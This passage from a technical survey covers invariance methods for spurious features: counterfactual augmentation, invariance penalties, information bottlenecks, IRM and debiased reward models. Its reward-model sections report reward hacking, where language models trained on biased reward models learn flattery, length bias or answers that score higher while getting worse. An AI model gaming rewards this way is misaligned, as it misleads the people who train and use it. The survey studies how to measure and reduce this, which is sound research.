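Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose every edit changes only the verb. Each original and its edited version then have different labels but the same numbers, adjectives and background details. In the combined data, these unedited features appear equally often with both labels, so a model learns to ignore them. This is desirable for spurious features, but the model also learns to ignore words such as "two", which may determine the label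 in new examples.

Joshi and He make this precise in a linear model. If the edits change every feature that properly determines the label, the best model gives the spurious features zero weight. If the edits miss some proper features, training on the edits can be worse than training without them. In the case they analyse, where the spurious and proper features have equally strong signals, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the proper signal.

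In the experiments, the language model RoBERTa scored 79.3% on new word insertions when trained on edits that inserted words, compared with 74.9% when trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On edits that changed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the model trained on ordinary examples. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases carried over better to other kinds of edit, probably because phrase replacements include many smaller changes. Training on more kinds of edit also improved accuracy on a different dataset, even with the total number of examples held fixed.

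Edits can strengthen an existing bias. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", and in Joshi and He's data, negation words were more strongly correlated with contradiction in the edited examples than in the originals. On two tests where negation did not signal a contradiction, training on the edited data lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on one and from 63.3% to 55.7% on the other.

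Language models can produce more varied edits than people who are told to change as little as possible. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites of reviews that reversed their sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, in some settings more than training on human edits did. *Counterfactual Adversarial Learning with Representation Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) mixes the internal representations of two examples instead of writing text, and looks for a small change that alters the model's prediction. But a model that relies on a spurious feature will also change its prediction when that feature changes. Without a person to judge whether the correct label has changed, the method cannot distinguish such a feature from a cause of the label.

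## Counterfactual invariance: why the right constraint depends on the graph

Counterfactual invariance means that a prediction stays the same under edits that should not affect it. For example, changing "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review should not change a program's estimate of how much the reviewer liked the food.

Veitch and colleagues turned this test into a definition. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if someone had set Z to z and left everything else alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

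f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The condition applies to every case, so checking it requires two versions of the same case, but ordinary data contain only one. Someone who wrote a cheerful review of a pair of shoes did not also write a gloomy one making the same points. A person or a language model can write a gloomy version, but nobody can confirm that the reviewer would have written it that way. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a signature, a condition that every invariant predictor must meet and that we can check in ordinary data that include Z.

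### Deriving the signatures

Let X⊥ be the part of the input that Z does not affect. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on X⊥ alone, so any independence between X⊥ and Z also holds for the predictions. The causal graph shows which independences to expect.

Suppose first that the input causes the label. Readers decide whether a review is helpful after reading it, so X⊥ → Y. If the product type U influences both the sentiment Z and the votes Y, the path between X⊥ and Z is X⊥ → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider, which blocks the path. With ⊥ between two variables meaning "is independent of", the signature is

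f(X) ⊥ Z

Conditioning on Y would open the path. In a simple hypothetical example, Y is whether a review gets votes, and a review gets them only when it is detailed, about a book, or both. Half of all reviews are detailed whatever the product, all book reviews are cheerful, and no others are. Detail and cheerfulness are independent overall. But among reviews with votes, half of the cheerful ones are detailed, while all of those that aren't cheerful are. A predictor based on detail alone is therefore invariant to sentiment, but its predictions are not independent of sentiment given Y.

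Now suppose that the label causes the input, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film determines the words of the review. Z is the film's genre, and the path becomes X⊥ ← Y ← U → Z. Here Y is a middle link, so the path is open until we condition on Y:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Selection changes the result only when the input causes the label. If Y and Z both affect whether a review is included in the data set, recorded as S, there is a path X⊥ → Y → S ← Z. Keeping only included reviews opens this path at S, and conditioning on Y blocks it. This works only if Y and Z have no common cause and Z does not affect Y through the input, because otherwise conditioning on Y would open a path through the common cause or the input.

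| Causal direction | Source of the link between Z and Y | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Input causes label | Common cause | f(X) independent of Z |
| Input causes label | Selection only | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Label causes input | Common cause or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

Kaur and colleagues add the case in which the label causes the attribute, as when a digit's label determines its colour. Here too, the prediction must be independent of the attribute given Y. They also prove that no single constraint is correct for every graph. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, derive the signatures from a general rule. If adjusting for a set of variables correctly gives the effect of Z on the prediction, an invariant prediction must be independent of Z given those variables.

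All of this assumes that Z and X⊥ do not share a cause. Veitch and colleagues warn that if they do, the constraints remove more information than necessary.

### What the wrong constraint discards

Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 chest X-rays. At hospital A, 80% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 20% do. At both hospitals, a cloudy patch appears in 75% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 25% of those without. Each image also contains a metal token that identifies the hospital.

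| Hospital | Diagnosis | X-rays | Cloudy patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pneumonia | 400 | 300 |
| A | no pneumonia | 100 | 25 |
| B | pneumonia | 100 | 75 |
| B | no pneumonia | 400 | 100 |

A model that diagnoses pneumonia from the token alone is right 80% of the time, the highest accuracy any model can achieve on these data. A model that uses only the patch is right 75% of the time. If the hospitals' pneumonia rates swap, the first model's accuracy falls to 20% and the second's stays at 75%.

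The disease causes the image, so the correct signature is independence of the hospital given the label. The patch model satisfies this because it flags 75% of patients with pneumonia and 25% of the others at both hospitals. But it violates plain independence, even though it never uses the token, because it flags 65% of all patients at hospital A and 35% at hospital B.

Plain independence requires a model to flag the same share of patients at both hospitals. A model that sees only the patch can meet this requirement only by ignoring the patch, which leaves it 50% accurate. The best model that meets the requirement is 62% accurate, and it has to use the token. For example, it can flag all 175 patches at hospital B but only 175 of the 325 at hospital A. The wrong constraint therefore discards valid evidence and makes predictions depend on the attribute it was supposed to remove.

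The patch model's accuracy survives the swap for a general reason, which Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove in a few lines. Let R_zy be the average error among cases with attribute z and label y. The total error is

R = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z | y) R_zy

If predictions are independent of Z given Y, then R_zy is the same for every z. The weights P(z | y) sum to one, so changing them has no effect on R. This holds only if the label frequencies P(y) stay the same and images still depend on disease and hospital in the same way. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies similar reasoning to data from several sources whose label frequencies can change.

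Fairness researchers call plain independence demographic parity and independence given the label equalized odds (or separation). Makar and D'Amour's result gives a reason to prefer equalized odds when the label causes the input. They caution that their description of the best predictor assumes little interaction between label and attribute. This assumption can fail with electrocardiograms, for instance, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

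Even the correct constraint can remove useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues consider a feature that is present only when the label Y and Z both equal 1. Whenever the feature appears, Y is 1 in any population, but an invariant predictor can't use it because it also depends on Z.

### Training with a penalty

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

prediction loss + λ × penalty

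The penalty measures how far the predictions are from satisfying the signature, and λ sets its strength. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. With a and a′ drawn from distribution P, b and b′ drawn from Q, and a function k that measures the similarity of two values,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

With a suitable k, this is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For a yes-or-no attribute, the marginal penalty compares the predictions for Z = 0 with those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results. The program computes the penalty on each batch of examples and needs Z only during training.

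Veitch and colleagues first tested the language model BERT on predicting whether an Amazon clothing review had a high rating. They added one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", and made the choice of ending correlate with the rating. They could then create exact counterfactuals by swapping the endings. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label (the rating) causes the input (the text). Swapping the endings changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, and as few as 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews.

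The next test used star ratings as a proxy for sentiment, the attribute of interest. The models predicted either helpfulness votes, which the text causes, or whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, a case where the product type causes the text. Swapping positive and negative adjectives gave approximate counterfactuals. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. The marginal penalty made the clothing model more sensitive to them, much as plain independence forces the hospital model to use the token.

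Veitch and colleagues trained these models on data in which the label matched the sentiment in 30% of reviews. On data where it matched in 80%, the helpfulness model without a penalty did worse than chance. The matching penalty gave the best accuracy on shifted data but reduced accuracy on data like the training set.

Another experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" often accompany the label "contradiction". Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the conditional penalty should be correct. The conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy in the worst group, whereas the marginal penalty did not help. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label. A constant predictor satisfies both signatures, so a low penalty alone is not evidence of a good model.

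### Why the signature does not guarantee invariance

A predictor can satisfy the signatures without being invariant, because the signatures describe distributions and invariance concerns individual cases. Suppose a predictor answers "yes" when a review is cheerful or mentions shoes, but not both. If half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones mention shoes, it answers "yes" half the time for each group. Its predictions are independent of sentiment, yet changing a review's sentiment always reverses the prediction. The exclusive-or counterexample to the deconfounder relies on the same difference between distributions and individual cases.

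Fawkes and Evans prove that independence alone puts no lower limit on how often predictions stay the same when Z changes. In their simplest example, Z directly affects a yes-or-no output that has the same distribution for both values of Z. If "yes" occurs half the time, anywhere from 0% to 100% of outputs could stay the same. If it occurs 10% of the time, at least 80% must stay the same, but only because "yes" is rare.

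They also show that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not affect. If sentiment influences every recorded feature of a review, only a constant predictor is invariant.

Veitch and colleagues accept that the signature is necessary but not sufficient. It can also fail if the training data lack some values of Z or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and X. Their experiments show that the penalty can reduce sensitivity, so training does not always find predictors like the exclusive-or one. Makar and D'Amour's proof does not require invariance in individual cases, so the signature may be enough for someone who only wants accuracy to survive a change in the link between Z and Y.

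### DISCO

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025; presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) extends the conditional constraint to several attributes at once. In its model, the label Y causes the input, and the unwanted attributes B may be confounders, attributes linked to Y by selection, or mediators that carry an unwanted effect of Y. They prove that making the prediction Ŷ independent of B given Y (Ŷ ⊥ B | Y) removes the spurious and indirect effects in all of these cases. This guarantee concerns the probabilities of predictions, so it is weaker than invariance in every individual case.

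Users must still decide which mediators are unwanted and record all the attributes. The data must also satisfy positivity, which requires each value of B to occur with each label, so some waterbirds must appear on land.

Kavak and colleagues measure dependence with distance correlation. Among examples with similar labels, they compute the distance between each pair's predictions and the distance between its attributes. After centring, a relation between the two sets of distances indicates dependence. The measure runs from 0 to 1, detects nonlinear relations, and works for numerical labels and attributes. Calculating it directly takes memory proportional to the cube of the batch size. DISCO_m saves memory by using a sample of reference points, while sDISCO rearranges the calculation to get the exact value with memory proportional to the square of the batch size.

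The first two rows below give R², the share of variation explained. The next three give accuracy averaged over the classes, and the last gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Data set and unwanted attribute | Ordinary training | DISCO_m | sDISCO | Best other method | Unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: horizontal position of a shape | 0.417 | 0.688 | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.757 |
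| Blob: brightness of a second blob | 0.281 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.748 | 0.889 |
| YaleB: direction of light on a face | 0.607 | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.708 | 0.976 |
| FairFace: skin tone | 0.744 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.904 |
| Waterbirds: background | 0.730 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.908 |
| MNLI: negation words | 0.616 | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.755 | – |

None of the test sets has the training bias, so these gains are relevant evidence. Much of the benefit comes from the conditional independence criterion, not from distance correlation. On Waterbirds, the best method was CIRCE, from *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), which uses a different penalty for the same criterion. The choice of measure still matters, since the conditional MMD penalty scored only 0.627 on MNLI. Except on MNLI, Kavak and colleagues chose their models using unbiased validation data, which many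 users will not have.

dSprites, a collection of computer-generated shapes, made it possible to produce true counterfactuals. Penalising both unwanted attributes nearly eliminated the effect of changing either one, while penalising only one left some sensitivity to both.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses, where people preferred one to the other. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. If people tended to prefer long or flattering responses, the reward model may reward length or flattery for its own sake.

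*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added MMD penalties to reward models. For length, the marginal penalty groups responses by length and compares the groups' scores. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for preferred and rejected responses.

To test for flattery, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into the preferred response 80% of the time and into the rejected one the other 20%. They then drew 50 responses to each test question from the trained language model. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%.

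In Wang and colleagues' causal graph, the response causes the preference, which implies the marginal penalty. But they inserted the phrase based on which response people preferred, so in these data the label causes the attribute. The result fits the rule from Kaur and colleagues, which gives the conditional signature in this case.

Other results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews in data that linked positive sentiment to a topic. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the topic bias most, but it lowered average accuracy on reviews mentioning the topic from 73.9% to 57.6%. The marginal penalty raised that accuracy to 88.0%. In a test of demographic discrimination, the marginal penalty gave the lowest overall bias score, 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for an ordinary reward model.

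Some newer methods do not require a named attribute. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's representation into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part, which they train to contain nothing that predicts the preference. When they planted a stock opening phrase mostly in preferred responses, their model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, while an ordinary reward model's fell by 11.4.

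The training objective does not explain this robustness, because the planted phrase predicts the preference. The objective therefore pushes the phrase out of the non-causal part and trains the causal part to keep it. Some of the benefit may come from a limit on how much information the causal part can hold, since an earlier reward model that had such a limit but did not separate causal from non-causal parts lost only 4.0 points.

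Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, leave training unchanged. They find neurons whose activity correlates with named biases and suppress them when the reward model scores a response. This affects fewer than 2% of its neurons.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a fixed amount of reward for each token (a word or part of a word) while training a small language model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty caused neither change. The penalty does not enforce independence from length, but a constraint that did would not restrict confidence either.

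A correction can also look successful only because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter responses, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before.

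Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. The language model trained on the corrected reward will produce a different distribution of responses, where other features may matter. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on such corrections reported enough evidence to certify success. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the trained model's responses, although this cannot detect a shift to an unmeasured feature.

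## Compression and invariance: what an information bottleneck removes

The penalties in the previous section work only on attributes that someone has named and recorded. An information bottleneck doesn't require those records, because it limits how much information a representation can hold about the input as a whole. The information it removes may include spurious features.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the method in 1999. With X for the input, Y for the label and T for the representation, the aim is to minimise

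I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term is the information T keeps about the input, and the second is the information it keeps about the label. The number β sets how many bits about the input are worth storing for one bit about the label. If β is 1 or less, a constant representation is optimal, because T is computed from the input and so can't hold more information about the label than about the input.

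*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* is one of several works that split the first term in two:

I(X; T) = I(T; Y) + I(X; T | Y)

The last part, I(X; T | Y), is the information T keeps about the input beyond the label. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) warns that strong compression can also suppress useful features, and penalises only this part. But substituting the split into the original objective gives I(X; T | Y) − (β − 1) I(T; Y). When computed exactly, the two versions have the same solutions once the weight is adjusted, so the conditional one is no better at excluding spurious features that predict the label.

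### How networks approximate the objective

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for photographs or long texts, so networks use bounds. In the variational version, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in T, and the network then draws the number at random. For any fixed distribution r(t), usually a standard normal one,

I(X; T) ≤ E_x[KL(p(t | x) ‖ r(t))]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus a penalty proportional to this bound. It therefore favours moving an input's distribution away from r only if doing so reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the penalty.

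A simpler approximation penalises the variance of the representation. Without added noise, the information that T contains about X is the entropy of T. Among continuous distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so reducing the variance lowers the maximum possible entropy. The substitute is rough because dividing every output by ten cuts the variance a hundredfold but leaves the same inputs distinguishable, unless noise of a fixed size is added.

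### A redundant feature costs bits

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use three small examples to show when compression removes a spurious feature. The first is a simplified version of telling cows from camels. The animal's shape is a fair bit that equals the label, and the background is a noisy copy of the shape. If the background matches 90% of the time, the options are:

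| Features kept | Cost in bits | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.47 | 0% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0% |
| Background only | 1 | 10% |

In general, keeping both features requires H(p) + log 2 of information, where p is the share of matching backgrounds, and keeping only the shape requires log 2. The background adds H(p) without improving accuracy, so compression removes it.

A classifier can have low training error and still use the background. Suppose a classifier adds the shape (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) to half the background value (1 for grass, 0 for sand) and answers "cow" if the total exceeds 0.75. It makes no training errors, and would make none if every camel moved to grass. But a pasture greener than any in training might have a background value of 2. A camel on it would then have a total of 1, and the classifier would answer "cow".

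In this example, ordinary gradient descent eventually stops using the background, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that a variance penalty speeds this up. With one setting of the penalty, the background's weight falls to at most 0.001 of the shape's weight by a time when the ratio under ordinary training is still at least 0.09.

Compression works here because the background is redundant once the shape is known. But in the X-ray example from the previous section, the cloudy patch and the hospital token each take one bit to encode. The patch gives 0.19 bits of information about the diagnosis and the token gives 0.28, so a bottleneck with room for only one would keep the token.

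### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, uses differences between environments. An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as the photographs from one region. IRM looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(· ∘ Φ) in every environment e

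Here R_e is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the output of Φ. Given the representation, the same classifier must therefore be the best possible in every environment.

Suppose the background matches the label in 90% of photographs from one region and 80% from another. A classifier that uses only the background should be 90% confident in the first region and 80% confident in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If a feature has the same relation to the label in every region, a single classifier based on it can be optimal in all of them. Such invariant features are often, but not always, causes of the label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires knowing which environment, here the region, each training example comes from. Later methods try to remove this requirement.

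Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment each time the representation changes. In practice, IRM multiplies the network's output by a factor w, fixes w at 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's error with respect to w. The penalty is zero when a small change in w would not reduce the error in any environment.

### When compression selects the spurious feature

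In Ahuja and colleagues' second example, the label is a noisy exclusive or (XOR) of two invariant bits, and a spurious bit is a noisy copy of the label. Suppose the noise flips the XOR 25% of the time, and the spurious bit is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. A classifier can then reach 75% accuracy using only the invariant bits, or 85% on average using only the spurious bit.

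Ahuja and colleagues point out that two invariant bits have more entropy than one spurious bit, so compression favours the spurious bit. A network could store only the XOR of the invariant bits, which takes one bit, but training would still favour the spurious bit because it predicts the label better and is no larger. An invariance constraint rules out the spurious bit because its reliability differs between environments.

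The third example needs both constraints. The label is a noisy copy of one invariant bit. The first spurious bit is a noisy copy of the invariant bit, and the second is a noisy copy of the label. Invariance rules out the second spurious bit because its reliability changes. But it allows a representation that keeps the first alongside the invariant bit, because the first adds no information about the label once the invariant bit is known, and compression then removes it for the same reason.

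The difference comes from the causal graph. A noisy copy of the invariant feature is redundant, but a noisy copy of the label carries information that the invariant feature lacks, so a method that rewards prediction also rewards keeping it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label given these features, and partially informative otherwise. They compare ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with IRM and with versions of both that add a bottleneck, IB-ERM and IB-IRM.

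Ahuja and colleagues' first new result is a proof that classification can fail however many training environments an algorithm has. Suppose that all the cows in the training data score above 1 on some measure of shape, all the camels score below −1, and the scores are bounded. Many boundaries fit these data equally well. If new animals can score between −1 and 1, the data don't determine which boundary is right, and every deterministic algorithm fails in some environment. Success requires the invariant features in new environments to take only values covered by the training data. Linear regression does not need this condition, because its numerical labels determine the slope of the line, while class labels only show which side of the boundary each example is on.

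Suppose instead that the invariant features stay within their training range. ERM and IRM then both succeed, even if they use the spurious features, as long as every combination of invariant and spurious features at test time also occurred in training. Both fail if the spurious features can take new values.

Adding a bottleneck solves this second case when the invariant features are fully informative. The proof assumes a linear classification task in which the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, independent noise. Under these conditions, both IB-ERM and IB-IRM generalise to new environments.

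In linear regression where the invariant features are only partially informative, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. The result requires more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions, so an image described by 1,000 numbers would need over 2,000 environments.

### Results on digits and photographs

The table gives accuracy in percent on four image tasks. Two are versions of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not in the test. In the label-preserving version, the label depends only on the digit. In the original version, noise changes some labels, and the colour follows the noisy label. The other two tasks use photographs, one from COCO and the other from Terra Incognita, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap dataset.

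| Data set | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, label-preserving | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |

The results on both digit tasks agree with the theory. When the digit is fully informative, the bottleneck provides the whole improvement. IRM provides nearly all of it in the original version, where compression alone raises accuracy from 17% to only 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

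The results on the two photograph datasets, COCO and Terra Incognita, are less clear. Ahuja and colleagues expect the invariant features to be fully informative in both, because people do not need the background to label a clear photograph. IB-ERM has the highest accuracy on both datasets, as expected. But IB-IRM, which should also succeed, is 6.6 points less accurate than IB-ERM on COCO and no better than IRM on Terra Incognita.

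A synthetic version of the cow and camel task shows the same weakness. With three training environments, ERM had an error of 42% and IRM 45%, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM had no error. With six, IB-ERM's error was 2% but IB-IRM's was 43%. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when it is unknown whether the invariant features are fully informative, because it is the only method with a guarantee whether or not they are. These results suggest that the guarantee is hard to achieve in practice. Ahuja and colleagues attribute the COCO result to the choice of settings and expect better tuning to help.

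### Criticisms of IRM

Part of the difficulty comes from IRM itself. Ahuja and colleagues cite three papers that criticize it: *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* by Kamath and colleagues (2021), and *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021). Their criticisms include that the gradient penalty can fail in nonlinear models and is difficult to tune. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that these also apply to IB-IRM, which uses the same penalty.

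A two-feature example shows how the penalty can fail to remove a spurious feature. Let the label be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature A equals the label 90% of the time in both environments. Feature B equals it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, and the two features' errors are independent. The best predictor that uses only A outputs 0.8 or −0.8 and has a mean squared error of 0.36.

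A second predictor outputs 0.96 when both features are +1 and 0.29 when only A is. Flipping the signs of both features flips the sign of its output. Multiplying its output by a constant would not reduce its error in either environment, so its penalty is zero. Its average error is 0.33, so it scores better on the training objective than the invariant predictor. If B later matches the label only 10% of the time, its error rises to 0.76, while the invariant predictor's stays at 0.36. The sign of its output still follows A, so the higher error comes from misplaced confidence. The penalty doesn't detect this problem because it only measures whether rescaling the output would reduce error. A more flexible classifier on top would produce different outputs in the two environments.

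### Correct in theory, wrong in a finite sample

An information bottleneck can retain a spurious feature even when the feature is redundant. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) simulates a numerical target with a few stable causes and a large block of proxies, which are noisy copies of the causes' combined effect. The proxies change sign in the new data. On these data, a linear bottleneck that received all the variables had an R² of −15.89, far worse than always predicting the average. The same method had an R² of 0.82 when it received only the causes.

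A theorem in the same paper implies that the two versions should agree when the exact covariances are known, because the proxies add nothing once the causes are known. The failure therefore seems to come from estimation error, since many proxies together can be almost indistinguishable from the causes in a limited sample. The bottleneck also adds little to ordinary regression here, because for a single numerical target its linear solution keeps only the direction that regression would use. The successful version requires knowing which variables are the causes, and compression was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

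### Compressing the model

Simplicity can also refer to the model instead of its representation. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as a way to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost is the length of the model's description plus the cost of the labels given the model:

total bits = L(model) + N × (bits per label)

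N is the number of training examples. A complicated model is worth using only if it saves more bits over the whole data set than it takes to describe the model.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 more bits per label than the best possible predictor. A robust rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 more per label. A third model, which also uses intricate clues about the environment, takes 10,000 bits and matches the best predictor. Counting the bits for both the model and the labels, the shortcut gives the shortest total description up to 4,500 examples, the robust rule from there to 90,000, and the third model after that. More data therefore first removes the reliance on the spurious shortcut, then introduces a reliance on spurious clues about the environment.

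Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks. The colours were an easy shortcut, while the watermarks predicted the label well but required the network to memorise many patterns. The team estimated each model's description length from how quickly a network learned the feature. The predicted data set size at which networks would switch features correlated with the observed size at 0.976. The theory assumes that each model uses a separate set of features, but the networks changed gradually and mixed features near the switch.

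### Other recent tests

Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, reports a broader failure in simulations of a system that its surroundings can influence. An encoder combines the system and its surroundings into one number and predicts that number's next value. Of 160 settings, the best encoder used the system alone only in the 40 where the surroundings had no influence on it. In the other 120, no strength of compression made the best encoder use the system alone.

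However, the score is the absolute size of the prediction error, which is small for any encoder whose output barely varies. In Liu's main example, the best-scoring encoder combines the system and its surroundings so that they nearly cancel out. Based on the published covariances, its output variance and prediction error are both about 0.074, so it predicts almost nothing about its own future. The encoder that uses the system alone has a larger error, 0.174, but predicts about 92% of its variance. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about an information bottleneck, which would not reward an encoder for a small error that comes only from low variance. The broader concern remains, because an encoder that uses the surroundings alone predicts 96% of its variance and would still score higher than the system on a measure in bits.

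*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives a simpler example. If healthier patients choose to take a drug, a bottleneck will keep information about their health because it predicts recovery, whatever effect the drug has. The next section covers one proposed remedy, which replaces I(T; Y) with a measure based on interventions.

Some recent designs use the bottleneck for a narrower purpose. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025) uses one to filter noise from each type of input. A learned mask then divides the result into causal and shortcut parts, and training recombines these parts at random to weaken their correlation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead limits each part of the representation to one named concept. This removes more of the unrelated information, but it lowers accuracy if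 the list of concepts is incomplete. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) finds that even when concepts are specified, spurious information can persist in them after regularisation, and that models still use it.

### Bottleneck reward models

*InfoRM* (2024) provides a larger test, using reward models. It put a variational bottleneck between the language model that reads a response and the layer that scores it, to limit reward hacking, where a model trained on those scores finds responses that score highly without being better.

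Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to four language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They state the objective with the conditional term I(X; T | Y), but their training loss uses the usual KL bound with a fixed Gaussian, so in practice this is the standard bottleneck. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, the bottleneck raised accuracy by 0.4 to 6.2 points in all 16 comparisons. On held-out data like the training set, it usually changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing spurious correlations would produce this pattern, but other kinds of regularisation could too.

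Miao and colleagues trained language models with these rewards and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the bottleneck reward model beat the same model trained with an ordinary reward model on 71% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13%. But on harmlessness prompts, it lost more often than it won (38% to 30%) against the model trained with an ordinary reward model and the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its responses to harmlessness prompts also got worse late in training, a sign that some reward hacking remained.

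Miao and colleagues tried to reduce this by adding a penalty on responses whose compressed representations lie far from those of the starting model's responses. The new version won 34% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 27%. The penalty discourages unusual responses of any kind, so this result does not show that the bottleneck itself removed the spurious features.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who developed a competing method, argue in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias because nothing in the objective refers to it. Their method penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the reward model's representation and a named bias.

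They tested InfoRM by adding "Yes, you are right." to responses in 80% of the training pairs. When the phrase appeared in the preferred response 70% of the time, an ordinary reward model chose correctly in 79.7% of test pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. InfoRM scored 84.0% and their method 86.2%. But InfoRM was still 2.2 points better than the ordinary model when the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so about half of InfoRM's 4.3-point advantage appears even when there is no bias to remove.

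In their test of length bias, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with several reward models and averaged the results on nine benchmarks. The average was 62.8% both before training and after training with InfoRM, compared with 63.3% after training with an ordinary reward model and 66.2% with their method.

InfoRM's worst result is in mathematics. Yang and colleagues, whose own reward model separates causal from non-causal factors, found that InfoRM chose the better of two solutions 66.1% of the time, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But a language model trained with InfoRM answered only 48.0% of problems correctly, compared with 66.9% before this training and 67.8% after training with the ordinary reward model. InfoRM's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest length as a possible cause, because the reward models they compared with their own, including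 InfoRM, gave lower scores to longer solutions. They may have tuned InfoRM less carefully than their own method, and their results for dialogue were much less extreme.

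## The causal information bottleneck

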